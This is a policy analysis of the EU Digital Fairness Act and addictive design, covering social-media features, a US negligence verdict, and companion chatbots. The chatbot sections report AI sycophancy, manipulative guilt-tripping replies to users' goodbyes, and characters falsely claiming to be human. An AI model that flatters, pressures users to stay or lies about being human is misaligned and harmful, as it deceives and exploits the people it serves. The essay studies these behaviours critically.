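Allcott and his co-authors compare the 0.09 with the effects of psychological treatments such as self-help and group training, which are roughly two and a half to four times as large. The effect is decent for a change that costs nothing, but much smaller than one would expect if social media were making most of its adult users ill.

Larger effects usually come from more drastic changes. Georgetown University describes a digital detox study in which 91% of participants improved on at least one major outcome and the average gain in attention was comparable to reversing about ten years of age-related decline. The attention result is interesting, but the 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because if a study measures three outcomes and each is as likely to rise as to fall by chance, seven in eight people will improve on at least one. A detox also removes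 far more than autoplay or endless scrolling, so even a large benefit would be little evidence about the effects of either feature.

Notifications may do more harm through interruption than through extra time. *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which one notification disrupted concentration for about seven seconds. The number of notifications and checks predicted distraction better than total screen time did. Seven-second disruptions could matter if they happen a hundred times a day, but the trial that turned notifications off for a week found no improvement in productivity or distraction, so it isn't clear that they add up to a noticeable effect.

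Small effects in short trials don't rule out large ones over years. An earlier version of *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) said in its title that small experimental effects are "compatible with large real-world effects". One reason is that an experiment usually changes the habits of scattered individuals. Someone who leaves Instagram for a month while all their friends stay on it loses touch with them, whereas if everybody cut down together, they might see each other more. Sleep lost over several years could also do damage that a six-week study wouldn't detect. These are good reasons to keep investigating, but they would apply equally if the long-term effects were small, so they aren't evidence that the effects are large.

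No experiment on a single feature shows that it causes a disorder. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in well-being when they switched users' feeds on X in either direction, and the Netflix study didn't measure health. Nearly all of this research is on adults, so the effects on children could well be worse.

### Design or circumstances

Some critics accept that a minority of people use social media compulsively but think regulators have misidentified the cause. In *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, Mbioh (2025) argues that EU law treats users as if a feature such as autoplay triggered compulsive use by itself. The DSA's preamble states that interface design "may cause addictive behaviour". Mbioh argues that among people with a serious problem, the stronger causes are anxiety, depression, loneliness, insecure work and a lack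 of company offline. A carer who can seldom leave the house, for example, may scroll for hours for company, and disabling autoplay would leave them just as isolated.

This is a useful corrective, but much of the research Mbioh cites reports associations between distress and scores on addiction scales. Lonely people may turn to their phones, or people who are always on their phones may become lonely, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between the two. The experiments on features are smaller and less striking, but the researchers changed the feature themselves, so they could test its effects more directly.

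The two explanations are also partly compatible. Mbioh calls engagement features "risk multipliers", which make an existing vulnerability worse. If endless scrolling added a fifth to everybody's use, somebody who would otherwise scroll for an hour a day would scroll for twelve more minutes, and somebody who would otherwise scroll for five hours because they are lonely would scroll for another hour. Loneliness would explain most of the second person's scrolling, but removing the feature would still save that person more time. Allcott and colleagues found an uneven distribution that fits this picture fairly well, with a few people losing over a hundred minutes a day to poor self-control and many losing hardly any. Mbioh supports having attention-seeking features off by default, together with mental-health care and programmes against loneliness.

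Mbioh also sees a contradiction in letting people switch the features off, because users too conditioned to stop won't use the switch, and users who can use it aren't controlled by the features. But self-control varies over the day, and someone who can't stop scrolling at midnight may be able to change a setting at lunch the next day. In the American experiment, 89% of participants did something similar by setting limits that took effect only the following day.

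The fullest case for the opposite view, that design is central, is ADDICT, a study that the Vienna Chamber of Labour commissioned from Laura Wiesböck and her colleagues at the Institute for Advanced Studies. Wiesböck objects to advice such as "digital detox" because it leaves the problem to individuals and ignores business models that reward compulsive use. Her team reviewed the research, drew up 55 questions about addictive design and applied them to Instagram and TikTok. According to AK EUROPA (2026), the chamber's Brussels office, the team found that each platform has at least 40 elements that promote addiction.

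The checklist is a good inventory, and an authority could use it to decide where to look. But a count of features doesn't measure their effects. People could spend very different amounts of time on two apps that share the same forty features. Experiments that remove one feature at a time may also have a weakness, because the other 39 are still there. Removing several together might have a larger effect than the separate results suggest, or a smaller one if the features have much the same effect.

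At a panel discussion in Brussels in March, after Wiesböck had presented the findings, Louise Beltzung of the Vienna chamber made a more persuasive argument for concentrating on design. She said that platforms, unlike nicotine, are not inherently addictive and could keep their users with good content rather than addictive features. Legislators can change an interface much more easily than they can cure loneliness. That is a sensible reason to regulate design even if it is the smaller cause, as long as nobody expects the regulation to deal with the larger one.

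### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google negligent in the design or operation of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or K.G.M., said she had become addicted to the two services as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million (Reuters, *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids*, 2026). TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

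The jurors decided that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley and that both companies had acted with malice, which made punitive damages possible, according to Fortune (2026). They also found that the companies had failed to warn of the dangers. Good Morning America (2026) reported that the jurors split ten to two on every question about negligence and warnings. A California civil verdict requires only nine of twelve votes.

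This lawsuit was a test case for thousands of similar ones still pending, and lawyers will use the verdict to estimate what those are worth. The verdict is much less useful as evidence about autoplay or endless scrolling. The jury had to decide whether negligence had probably harmed one person, based on the evidence each side's lawyers chose to present. A substantial factor need not be the main cause, so the jurors could accept that Kaley had other troubles and still find for her. They also judged each service as a whole, and nobody tested how she would have fared without a particular feature. One juror said afterwards that they had wanted the companies "to feel it", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). That is a proper purpose for punitive damages, but it has no bearing on whether the companies' features caused harm.

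The law also affected which causes the jury heard about. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects companies from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay, which they said led to longer and less intentional use. They had a strong incentive to say little about upsetting posts, even if those did some of the damage. Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Even if that is true of teenagers in general, it may not be true of Kaley.

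On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial and rejected their argument that Section 230 protects them (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). YouTube filed a notice of appeal on 13 July, less than a week after Meta, with the detailed arguments to follow (Huamani, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*, 2026). An appeal court would mostly review the law the judge applied and would be unlikely to reconsider whether the features harmed Kaley.

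One of YouTube's main arguments at the trial was that it is a streaming service and not social media. That argument would not help it in Europe, because the DFA would cover both.

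## Chatbots that simulate a relationship

Autoplay and endless scrolling keep people watching by removing natural stopping points. A chatbot normally produces nothing until the user writes something, so it can't rely on this. Users need a reason to reply, and the feeling that somebody is waiting for an answer is a strong one.

Article 17 of the DFA covers some chatbots as well as feeds and video players. Domínguez de Olazábal calls this part of the published text "certain AI interactions". According to *EU priprema zakon protiv zavisnosti od društvenih mreža i AI četbotova*, the measures in the leaked draft would apply to AI systems that simulate personal relationships to encourage users to keep interacting with a chatbot. Adults could switch such functions off or leave them on, as with autoplay.

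### Where friendliness ends

To fit the draft's description, a chatbot has to simulate a personal relationship, and the simulation has to encourage the user to continue. Ordinary politeness, such as wishing someone luck with an exam, meets neither condition. A chatbot does simulate a personal relationship if it tells users that it missed them or that it feels hurt when they spend the evening with friends.

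A chatbot might ask how the user's dog is doing after an operation. This could be part of a simulated friendship or just considerate, so the classification depends on the second condition. If a company tested two versions and kept the one that asked about the dog because people then wrote more messages, it could hardly deny the purpose. Even without test records, an authority could argue that the effect was foreseeable. A customer-service bot called Emma is an easier case. It has a name and a cheerful manner, but the company pays for every minute and wants conversations to be short.

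The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* states that chatbots "frequently initiate personal and intimate relationships with users". When they do, the company's design is plainly responsible. But many users ask for the relationship themselves, and some write the character's whole biography, which makes responsibility harder to assign. A company could then argue that it merely followed instructions. That argument works for the relationship itself, but not for behaviour the user didn't ask for, such as protesting whenever they log off.

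The proposed rule for minors has a different test. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, quotes the KIDS Act as targeting simulated relationships "likely to create emotional dependencies". Someone can depend heavily on a companion they talk to for ten minutes a day. The rule for minors could cover this, but Article 17 might not, because it concerns compulsive or excessive use.

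### Persona, memory and flattery

A persona is the character that a chatbot presents, with a name, a manner and often a face or voice. Companies create it through training and written instructions that the user doesn't see. It gives users a particular character to return to.

Memory makes the character seem to know the user. A language model starts each conversation without a record of earlier ones, so the company stores facts from past chats and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. This is useful in a way that a streak isn't, because the user doesn't have to explain again who their sister is. But like a streak, it gives them more to lose by leaving, because a rival service wouldn't have those facts.

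An American bill would restrict both techniques for minors. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Representative Becca Balint's Addictive Design Act lists avatars, typing bubbles and the use of personal information from previous conversations as potentially addictive. The bill also lists conversations of more than two hours, and demands for payment or further engagement before a conversation can continue. Most of these are easier for an inspector to check than a "simulated relationship". But the list would cover a homework assistant that remembers which equations a pupil finds difficult, but not a chatbot without an avatar that tells users in plain text that it loves them.

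Chatbots can learn to flatter users without anyone intending it. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because the update made it praise users for almost anything. The company later said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other training signals against flattery.

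*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, but were less willing to repair the conflict. An authority would struggle to call flattery a simulated relationship, since a model can flatter a first-time user. Flattery probably falls under Article 17 only as part of a larger pattern.

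### Follow-up messages and farewells

Some chatbots message users first. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on internal documents about a Meta project to train customisable chatbots to send unprompted follow-ups. A chatbot could send one only within 14 days of a conversation in which the user had sent at least five messages, and it had to stop if the user ignored the first follow-up. These limits are sensible, but the follow-ups are still notifications, and they draw on both the chatbot's persona and its memory. A message from a familiar character asking how the job interview went is harder to ignore than one from a video app about a new series.

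Such messages may also fall under the blacklist's ban on fake notifications. A user who chose a chatbot named Anna as a companion knows what the notification "Anna sent you a message" means. The case for a ban is much stronger on a dating or messaging app where real people also send messages.

The best evidence on any of these techniques concerns how chatbots respond when users say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp collected 1,200 replies that six popular companion apps gave to farewells. They used a language model to simulate users who chatted realistically and then said goodbye. Five of the apps answered with an emotionally manipulative message 37% of the time on average, ranging from about 14% on Chai to nearly 60% on PolyBuzz. The apps' characters complained that the user was leaving already, hinted at a secret or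 a photo, claimed to need the user, ignored the goodbye, or described grabbing the user's arm.

The researchers then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults, who chatted with a companion and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply when they said goodbye. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though this is less dramatic than it sounds because people who got a neutral reply wrote almost nothing more. People stayed because they were curious about the hint or annoyed by the pressure, not because they enjoyed the conversation more. Clingy and coercive replies also made people more inclined to abandon the app, which suggests that these tactics may be bad for business.

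The sixth app, a well-being service called Flourish, produced no manipulative farewells at all. A company can therefore run a companion without them.

Some of these replies might be illegal under the DFA even with an off switch. According to Eastmoney, the blacklist includes repeatedly asking users to change a decision they have already made, and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. The DFA counts continued use as a transactional decision, so a chatbot that pleads three times after a user says goodbye may well fall under the first item. A single "Already?" probably doesn't count as repeated asking. The Commission probably didn't have conversation in mind when it wrote these items, since they fit pop-up windows much better.

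### Subscriptions and advertisements

Most companion apps sell subscriptions. When a subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, longer chats bring the company no extra revenue, and every reply uses some computing power. The company benefits most from subscribers who are attached enough to renew but write little, so flat fees give it more reason to encourage attachment than long hours of use.

Some apps charge for parts of the relationship. Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, has offered a friend for free and a romantic partner to paying users. The best time to ask for money is therefore when the user feels closest to the character. Apps that sell individual messages or virtual gifts also have a reason to prolong conversations.

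Advertising gives companies a more direct reason to prolong conversations, since each further exchange is another place to put an ad. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, at first for adults in the United States who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. It promised to label the ads, place them below the answers, keep them away from subjects such as mental health, and prevent advertisers from influencing the answers. It also said that it did not optimise ChatGPT for the time users spend on it.

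In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Goutbeek (2026) calls the decision a turning point for Europe. More than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT, and a significant share say in surveys that they rely on it for emotional support, mental-health questions or relationship advice. Goutbeek argues that advertising gives AI companies the same incentives that degraded social media, and that the risks of AI are much harder for users and regulators to detect.

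The second half of that argument is stronger. Anyone can see that a video has started by itself, but only the company has enough conversations to notice that a model has become slightly warmer. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time is useful, and people could hold the company to it. But a company can keep that promise, still select models for good ratings or frequent return visits, and end up with much the same chatbot as if it had optimised for time. None of this proves that ads cause clingy behaviour. The five companion apps with manipulative farewells had them well before ChatGPT carried any ads.

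The DFA's rules on advertising would only partly protect somebody who confides in a chatbot. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains, Article 12 forbids traders to target ads through profiling that uses special categories of data, which under EU privacy law include health, religion and sexual orientation. Information about a person's depression is health data, but information about loneliness or a divorce on its own probably isn't. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't include it. So a company could apparently show dating-site ads to people whose messages suggest they are lonely.

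The DFA is stricter about chatbots that can make purchases. Article 26 covers AI agents that can conclude contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by two lawyers at William Fry, explains that an agent whose provider is paid for proposing a contract must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has told the agent to buy things without asking. The lawyers compare this to a duty of loyalty, under which an agent has to put its principal first. A companion chatbot that only talks isn't an agent in this sense, so its provider would have no comparable duty to disclose that it earns more when the user stays up late.

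Many services will soon act as both companion and shopping agent, if they don't already. A chatbot that recommends a mattress after six months as someone's confidant would have to disclose its commission if it can also place the order. If it only supplies a link, just the general rules on hidden advertising would apply.

### Whether companions relieve loneliness

De Freitas, who led the research on farewells, had earlier led the best-known work in favour of companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that a short session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long experiment, participants felt less lonely after each day's session. The chatbot helped mainly when it made people feel heard.

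These benefits are real but short-lived. The experiments measured how people felt right after a conversation, and a week is too short to show whether someone with a companion makes fewer human friends. The comparison with another person is also limited, because that person was a stranger in a chat window.

Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika (*npj Mental Health Research*, 2024). Thirty, or 3%, volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and relied on people who had stayed with the app, so nobody can infer from it how often Replika has this effect. But even a few such cases are a good reason not to take companion chatbots away from adults who want them.

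The largest early trial of longer use came from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, and spent less time with other people.

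The trial does not show that chatbots make people lonely, although newspapers reported it that way. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topics but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked more. There was also no group without a chatbot for comparison. In the randomised comparisons, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than conversations on topics they chose freely. The voices at first seemed better than text on both loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users. The expressive voice is the condition most relevant to Article 17 because it was the closest in the trial to a warmer persona, and it did no clear harm.

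In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They ran randomised trials with 3,532 people, some of whom used the model for a month. People found a moderately relationship-seeking model the most attractive, and very pushy versions put them off. Over the month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, but they grew more attached to them and more interested in AI companionship in future. Their psychological and social health didn't noticeably improve.

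This is the most relevant experiment for Article 17 because it isolates the simulated relationship from the rest of the chatbot. Its results also resemble the pattern economists look for in addiction, in which people want something more than they enjoy it. But the month of use produced no general decline in well-being, so the trial is better evidence for a switch than for a ban.

Figures from ordinary use suggest that strong attachment to general assistants is rare. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues ran an automated classifier on about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found severe signs of attachment in roughly one in 1,200. Anthropic took part in the research and supplied the data, and the classifier assessed only the conversations, not the users' lives outside them. Even a rate this low would mean a great many people on a service with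 hundreds of millions of users. Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their judgement, the same problem OpenAI had with its thumbs-up button. Attachment would presumably be far more common on companion apps, since people install them for that purpose.

### Turning it off in an assistant and in a companion

A general assistant can keep nearly all its value without its warmth. Someone who uses it for recipes, tax forms and occasional emotional support could switch off the simulated relationship and still get help with practical tasks. This would cost the company little. OpenAI already lets ChatGPT users choose among several personalities, adjust how warm the replies are, and turn off memory separately.

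A legal off switch would still need careful design. Users shouldn't have to give up the chatbot's memory of a nut allergy, which has nothing to do with a relationship, to stop it from writing that it has been thinking about them. The switch would also be less reliable than one for autoplay, because a model instructed to be businesslike will mostly comply but sometimes drift back to simulating a relationship in a long, emotional conversation. An authority could test the switch by copying the method of De Freitas and his colleagues, sending a thousand goodbyes with the switch in each position and counting the replies that try to keep the user from leaving.

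People also miss a chatbot's warmth when it is gone. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again. A switch that users control avoids this kind of loss, because nobody else decides when the character disappears.

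If a user turns off the simulated relationship in the companion app Replika, they are left with a mediocre general chatbot, and they could get a better one elsewhere for free. Anyone willing to give up the relationship can delete the app, so on a literal reading Article 17 would give users of companion apps a right they already have.

It would give them more if the feature were only the part of the relationship that prolongs use, just as autoplay is a feature of a streaming service but the plots of its shows are not. A company can stop its chatbot from making users feel guilty for leaving, sending unprompted messages and acting jealous, while keeping its character, memory and affection. Flourish is an example. On this reading, the relationship is a companion app's content, and only the clingy behavior counts as the feature. The draft's wording suggests otherwise, since it names the simulation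 of a relationship and treats prolonged use as its purpose. Parliament and the Council could fix this by adding a sentence that requires separate controls.

A company could defeat either version in two ways. It could wipe the character's memory when the user turns the relationship off, so that someone who tried the switch for a weekend would lose years of shared history. It could also have the character plead with the user not to press the switch. According to Sibony and colleagues' overview of the proposal, Article 29 bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the DFA's digital rules. The pleading would very clearly breach this ban. Wiping the memory would too, unless the company had a technical reason for it, which is hard to imagine.

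People grieve over these characters. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after the Italian data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Many users wrote online that their companion had become a stranger, and the company later restored the function for existing customers. If turning off a relationship is this painful, some of the people who would benefit most from the option will never use it.

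### A lonely adult under Article 5(3)

Suppose a divorced man of 58, who has a job and no diagnosis, talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every night. Each time he says goodnight, the character tells him that it dreads being alone, and he usually stays another half hour. His loneliness becomes legally relevant if an authority challenges the goodnight message under the general ban on unfair practices, because the authority must then decide whose reaction to judge the message by. It is irrelevant if the app lacks a required off switch, since that is unfair in itself.

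An authority starts by judging a practice from the standpoint of the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant and would presumably log off. Article 5(3) lets it use the standpoint of vulnerable people instead. The man fits none of the UCPD's categories of vulnerability, so he would have to rely on the DFA's addition. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes it, this covers "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair judgement.

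Sibony and colleagues welcome the addition because it takes account of a person's circumstances, not just categories. On their reading, the man has a fair case. His divorce is a misfortune, his long isolation is a circumstance, and his inability to end a conversation he has decided to end is evidence of impaired judgement.

Domínguez de Olazábal finds the wording too narrow because being vulnerable is "no longer enough". She says loneliness, exhaustion, financial pressure and emotional distress change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer such weaknesses from behaviour and adapt to them. A person can be lonely enough to give in to a chatbot's pleading without being in a grave condition. The company's lawyers would argue that the man manages his work and money well, and that loneliness is common while a grave circumstance should be exceptional.

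Each reading is partly right, because they compare the text with different things. The text is wider than the UCPD. But the Commission's 2021 guidance on that directive had already described the list of vulnerabilities as non-exhaustive and included vulnerability that depends on context, without a gravity requirement. A court that applied the new wording as written could therefore protect fewer people than one that followed the guidance.

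The origin of the phrase helps the man a little. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog traces it to Article 9(c) of the UCPD, on aggressive practices, which concerns a trader who knows about a customer's misfortune and exploits it. While a door-to-door seller might learn of a bereavement by chance, a companion app stores the customer's full account of the divorce in his own words and puts it into the model's input. Whether a company "knows" what only its software has processed is an open question, but the company would find it awkward to argue about.

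Authorities may also have an easier route, because the UCPD already judges a practice directed at a particular group by the average member of that group, whatever the trader's reason for choosing it. If an app advertises itself to people who have nobody to talk to, its average customer is lonely, and the authority doesn't have to prove anything grave about that customer. The DFA carries over the directive's substance, so this rule should remain. It wouldn't help a lonely person who uses a general assistant, because companies market those to everybody.

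Parliament could drop the reference to gravity, or name loneliness and distress as examples. The DSA Observatory goes further and wants the law to acknowledge a structural asymmetry between companies and their users. The law would then treat vulnerability as the normal condition online. That fits someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year, but if everybody counts as vulnerable, an authority would no longer have a reason to look more closely at the people who suffer most.

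### What the AI Act already covers

The AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) forbids systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and also sets a threshold of significant harm.

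Roeingh points out that legislators didn't have relationships with chatbots in mind when they wrote the Act. The ban would probably cover a companion that persuaded a desperate user to empty a savings account or not to seek treatment. It would rarely cover the goodnight message, because another half hour of conversation isn't significant harm. A thousand such half hours may be, but an authority would have to show that the messages caused the extra conversation and that it damaged this person's health. The evidence on loneliness is far too weak for that. Loneliness also doesn't fit easily into a "social or economic situation", for which the Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of a minority as examples.

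*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), recommends rules on manipulation that don't require physical harm, and stricter requirements for more immersive companions. The AI Act's preamble already counts serious damage to psychological health as harm, so the bigger obstacle is the Act's requirement that harm be "significant". BEUC also wants to make it easier for victims who sue to prove psychological damage and be compensated for it, which would help more than another ban with a high threshold. A legal article, *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice*, similarly gives consumer law the main role against addictive designs and calls the AI Act's role "merely complementary".

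The duty to tell people they are talking to a machine is newer. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?* describes it as now in force. Providers must design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person.

Some characters still claim to be human. In *The Ticker Tape* (Phillips), a law lecturer at the University of Leicester records what companion chatbots replied in November 2026 when she asked whether they were human. One character on Character.AI said she was, and an Oscar Wilde character on the same site replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". A chatbot on another service, Nastia, admitted that it wasn't quite human but said it felt very much alive. The AI Act doesn't apply in Britain, so these chats don't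 prove a breach. Within the EU, a company could argue that a label on the screen satisfies the duty and that nobody would mistake a chatbot for Oscar Wilde. That defence is reasonable for the Wilde character but much weaker for an invented woman who claims to be human when a user sincerely asks.

Telling users that a chatbot is software does little to reduce attachment. Replika's users knew this and still grieved. New York requires companion apps to repeat the notice every three hours in a long conversation, including for adults. The AI Act has no such requirement. A repeated notice would probably help more by interrupting the conversation than by informing the user.

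The Act also requires notice when a system recognises emotions, but its definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The requirement would therefore apply to a companion chatbot that detects sadness in a user's tone of voice, but not to one that detects it in typed messages.

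## Off switch, off by default, or ban

Legislators could protect adults from a feature such as autoplay in three main ways. With an off switch, autoplay is on when people first open the app, but they can disable it. If autoplay is off by default, videos don't play automatically unless the user turns it on. A ban removes autoplay for everyone, including people who like it. Article 17 of the DFA provides an off switch, the mildest of the three.

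The Commission chose an off switch for adults, although it used stricter models elsewhere in the same proposal. Annex I bans ten dark patterns outright. Article 14 would make companies disable virtual currencies by default for minors until a parent approves, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

### How the switch must work

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, told journalists when she presented the proposal that the option to disable a feature must be "very visible" (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, netzpolitik.org). A control four menus deep would fail that standard. A button on the video player and a prominent page in the settings might both pass. Viewers would see the button while deciding whether to keep watching, but only people already looking for the option would find the settings page.

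An off switch is also of little use if the feature doesn't stay off. As Sibony and colleagues describe it, Article 29's ban on circumvention should prevent this kind of evasion. A company would presumably breach Article 29 if it provided a switch but turned autoplay back on after every update, or if it made pages load slowly for everyone who had turned off endless scrolling. A setting that applies to the phone but not to the television is harder to judge, because some people want different settings on different devices.

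The DSA's rule on feeds without profiling shows why a user's choice needs to last. Since August 2023, the largest platforms have had to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling. Facebook and Instagram offered one, but their apps went back to the personalised feed when users closed and reopened them. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025, after users had spent two years having to repeat their choice, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make it last. Meta said it would appeal. The more precisely the final text of Article 17 defines how long a choice lasts, the less authorities will need to argue about what counts as circumvention.

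Article 29 can stop companies from sabotaging the switch, but it doesn't oblige them to persuade anyone to use it. A company that provides a clear, lasting control complies even if only 2% of its users ever try it.

### What the Commission considered and rejected

In early 2025 Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou, who heads the Commission's consumer law unit, told a conference that letting users turn off addictive features was "a real possibility". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the Commission was then also considering turning such features off by default and banning particularly harmful ones aimed at children.

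According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. It did so in its impact assessment, where it compares options before proposing a law, but rejected the idea partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience.

The Commission's concern about business models suggests that it expected most people with an off switch to leave the features on. A company loses about the same advertising revenue from a viewer who turns autoplay off as from one who never turns it on. For off by default to disrupt its business much more than an off switch, many more people would have to end up without autoplay. People might leave the features on because they like them, in which case the concern about consumers' experience is a good one, or because they never get round to changing the setting.

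Domínguez de Olazábal argues against the Commission's choice by citing the Commission's own consultation. Among respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% favoured having the features off by default, with consumers free to opt in. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports this as 877 of 1,509 people and organisations. Those 877 were just over half of all 1,733 respondents in the main analysis, which left out a campaign of 1,594 coordinated responses.

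The result is weaker evidence against an off switch than it appears. Respondents could tick several measures, and 53% ticked "more control" over addictive features. At least 162 respondents must have chosen both, so they weren't picking one remedy over the other. The Netherlands was also overrepresented, with 38% of the consumers who gave a country but only about 4% of the EU's population. The summary warns that the responses aren't representative, but Agence Europe covered its publication under the headline *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*.

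Support also differed between consumers and businesses. At least 53% of consumers who wanted EU action backed each of the listed measures on addictive design, except a ban on certain features for minors. Among large companies that wanted action, support ranged from 15% to 32%, and among business associations from 12% to 18%.

Most respondents (78%) wanted addictive features off by default for minors, but only 31% wanted certain features prohibited for them. Although the group was keen on regulation, most did not ask for a ban even for the users they were most worried about. A few respondents wrote in to ask for a universal ban.

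### The argument from inertia

The German Social Democrat MEP Katarina Barley wants addictive features off by default for adults too. She told netzpolitik.org that it isn't enough to make users responsible for switching the features off. EDRi takes the same position on features that give people an incentive to spend time or money.

The argument against relying on an off switch starts from people's tendency to keep the settings they are given, even when changing them takes a few seconds. Companies also design the switch and lose money when people use it, so they have a reason to make it dull to look at and tiresome to use. Users have to know that a feature exists, notice that it takes up their time, find the control, and do the same on every other service. Someone with twelve apps, each with five such features, would face sixty decisions. Those who manage it will mostly be organised and well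 rested, and they probably need the protection least.

But the argument also assumes, though its supporters rarely say so, that people who leave a feature on through inertia would be better off without it. If they are happy with autoplay, their inertia harms nobody, and switching autoplay off by default only makes them go into the settings to turn it back on.

There is good evidence that people tend to stick with defaults. Ebeling and Lotz (2015) ran an experiment with almost 42,000 German households on an energy supplier's website. When customers had to choose a green tariff actively, about 7% of those who bought a contract took it. When the website preselected it, about 69% did, although it cost more. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 sets of results on defaults and found a sizeable effect on average, but it varied widely.

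Defaults don't always change what people do. Bronchetti and colleagues (2013) tested one that put part of low-income Americans' tax refunds into savings bonds unless they objected. It didn't raise saving, apparently because people already had plans for the money. Defaults therefore seem to matter most when people have no firm preference, and most people probably have none about a countdown between two videos.

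Notifications are a closer comparison to Article 17. iPhone apps have long had to ask before sending any, while Android apps could send them without asking until Google introduced a similar requirement in 2022. Before that change, marketing companies such as Airship reported that around half of iPhone users and at least four in five Android users received notifications. iPhone and Android users differ in other ways, but such a wide gap is hard to explain without the different defaults.

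Supporters of an off-by-default rule often point to Apple's tracking prompt. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. Before that, users could limit tracking in a settings menu, but most never did. Once apps had to ask, most users refused. Estimates of how many agreed range from under a fifth to nearly half, depending on the analytics company and whether it counted people who never saw the prompt.

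That is a large change, but besides altering a default, Apple showed everyone a prompt and controlled the wording of the buttons, one of which reads "Ask App Not to Track". Far more people would probably accept autoplay if an app asked, because it gives them something they can see, unlike tracking.

Screen-time tools have a mixed record. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set limits on their social media use, but they had the researchers' help. TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used the app for 60 minutes in a day, according to internal documents from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky that NPR reported on in 2024. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, evidently because teenagers could enter a passcode and carry on.

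Legislators could repeat that mistake with an off-by-default rule. If the rule lets apps offer to turn autoplay on at the end of every episode, people will make the choice when they most want another one. A default protects people only if changing it takes a separate decision, preferably at another time.

### A hundred million users

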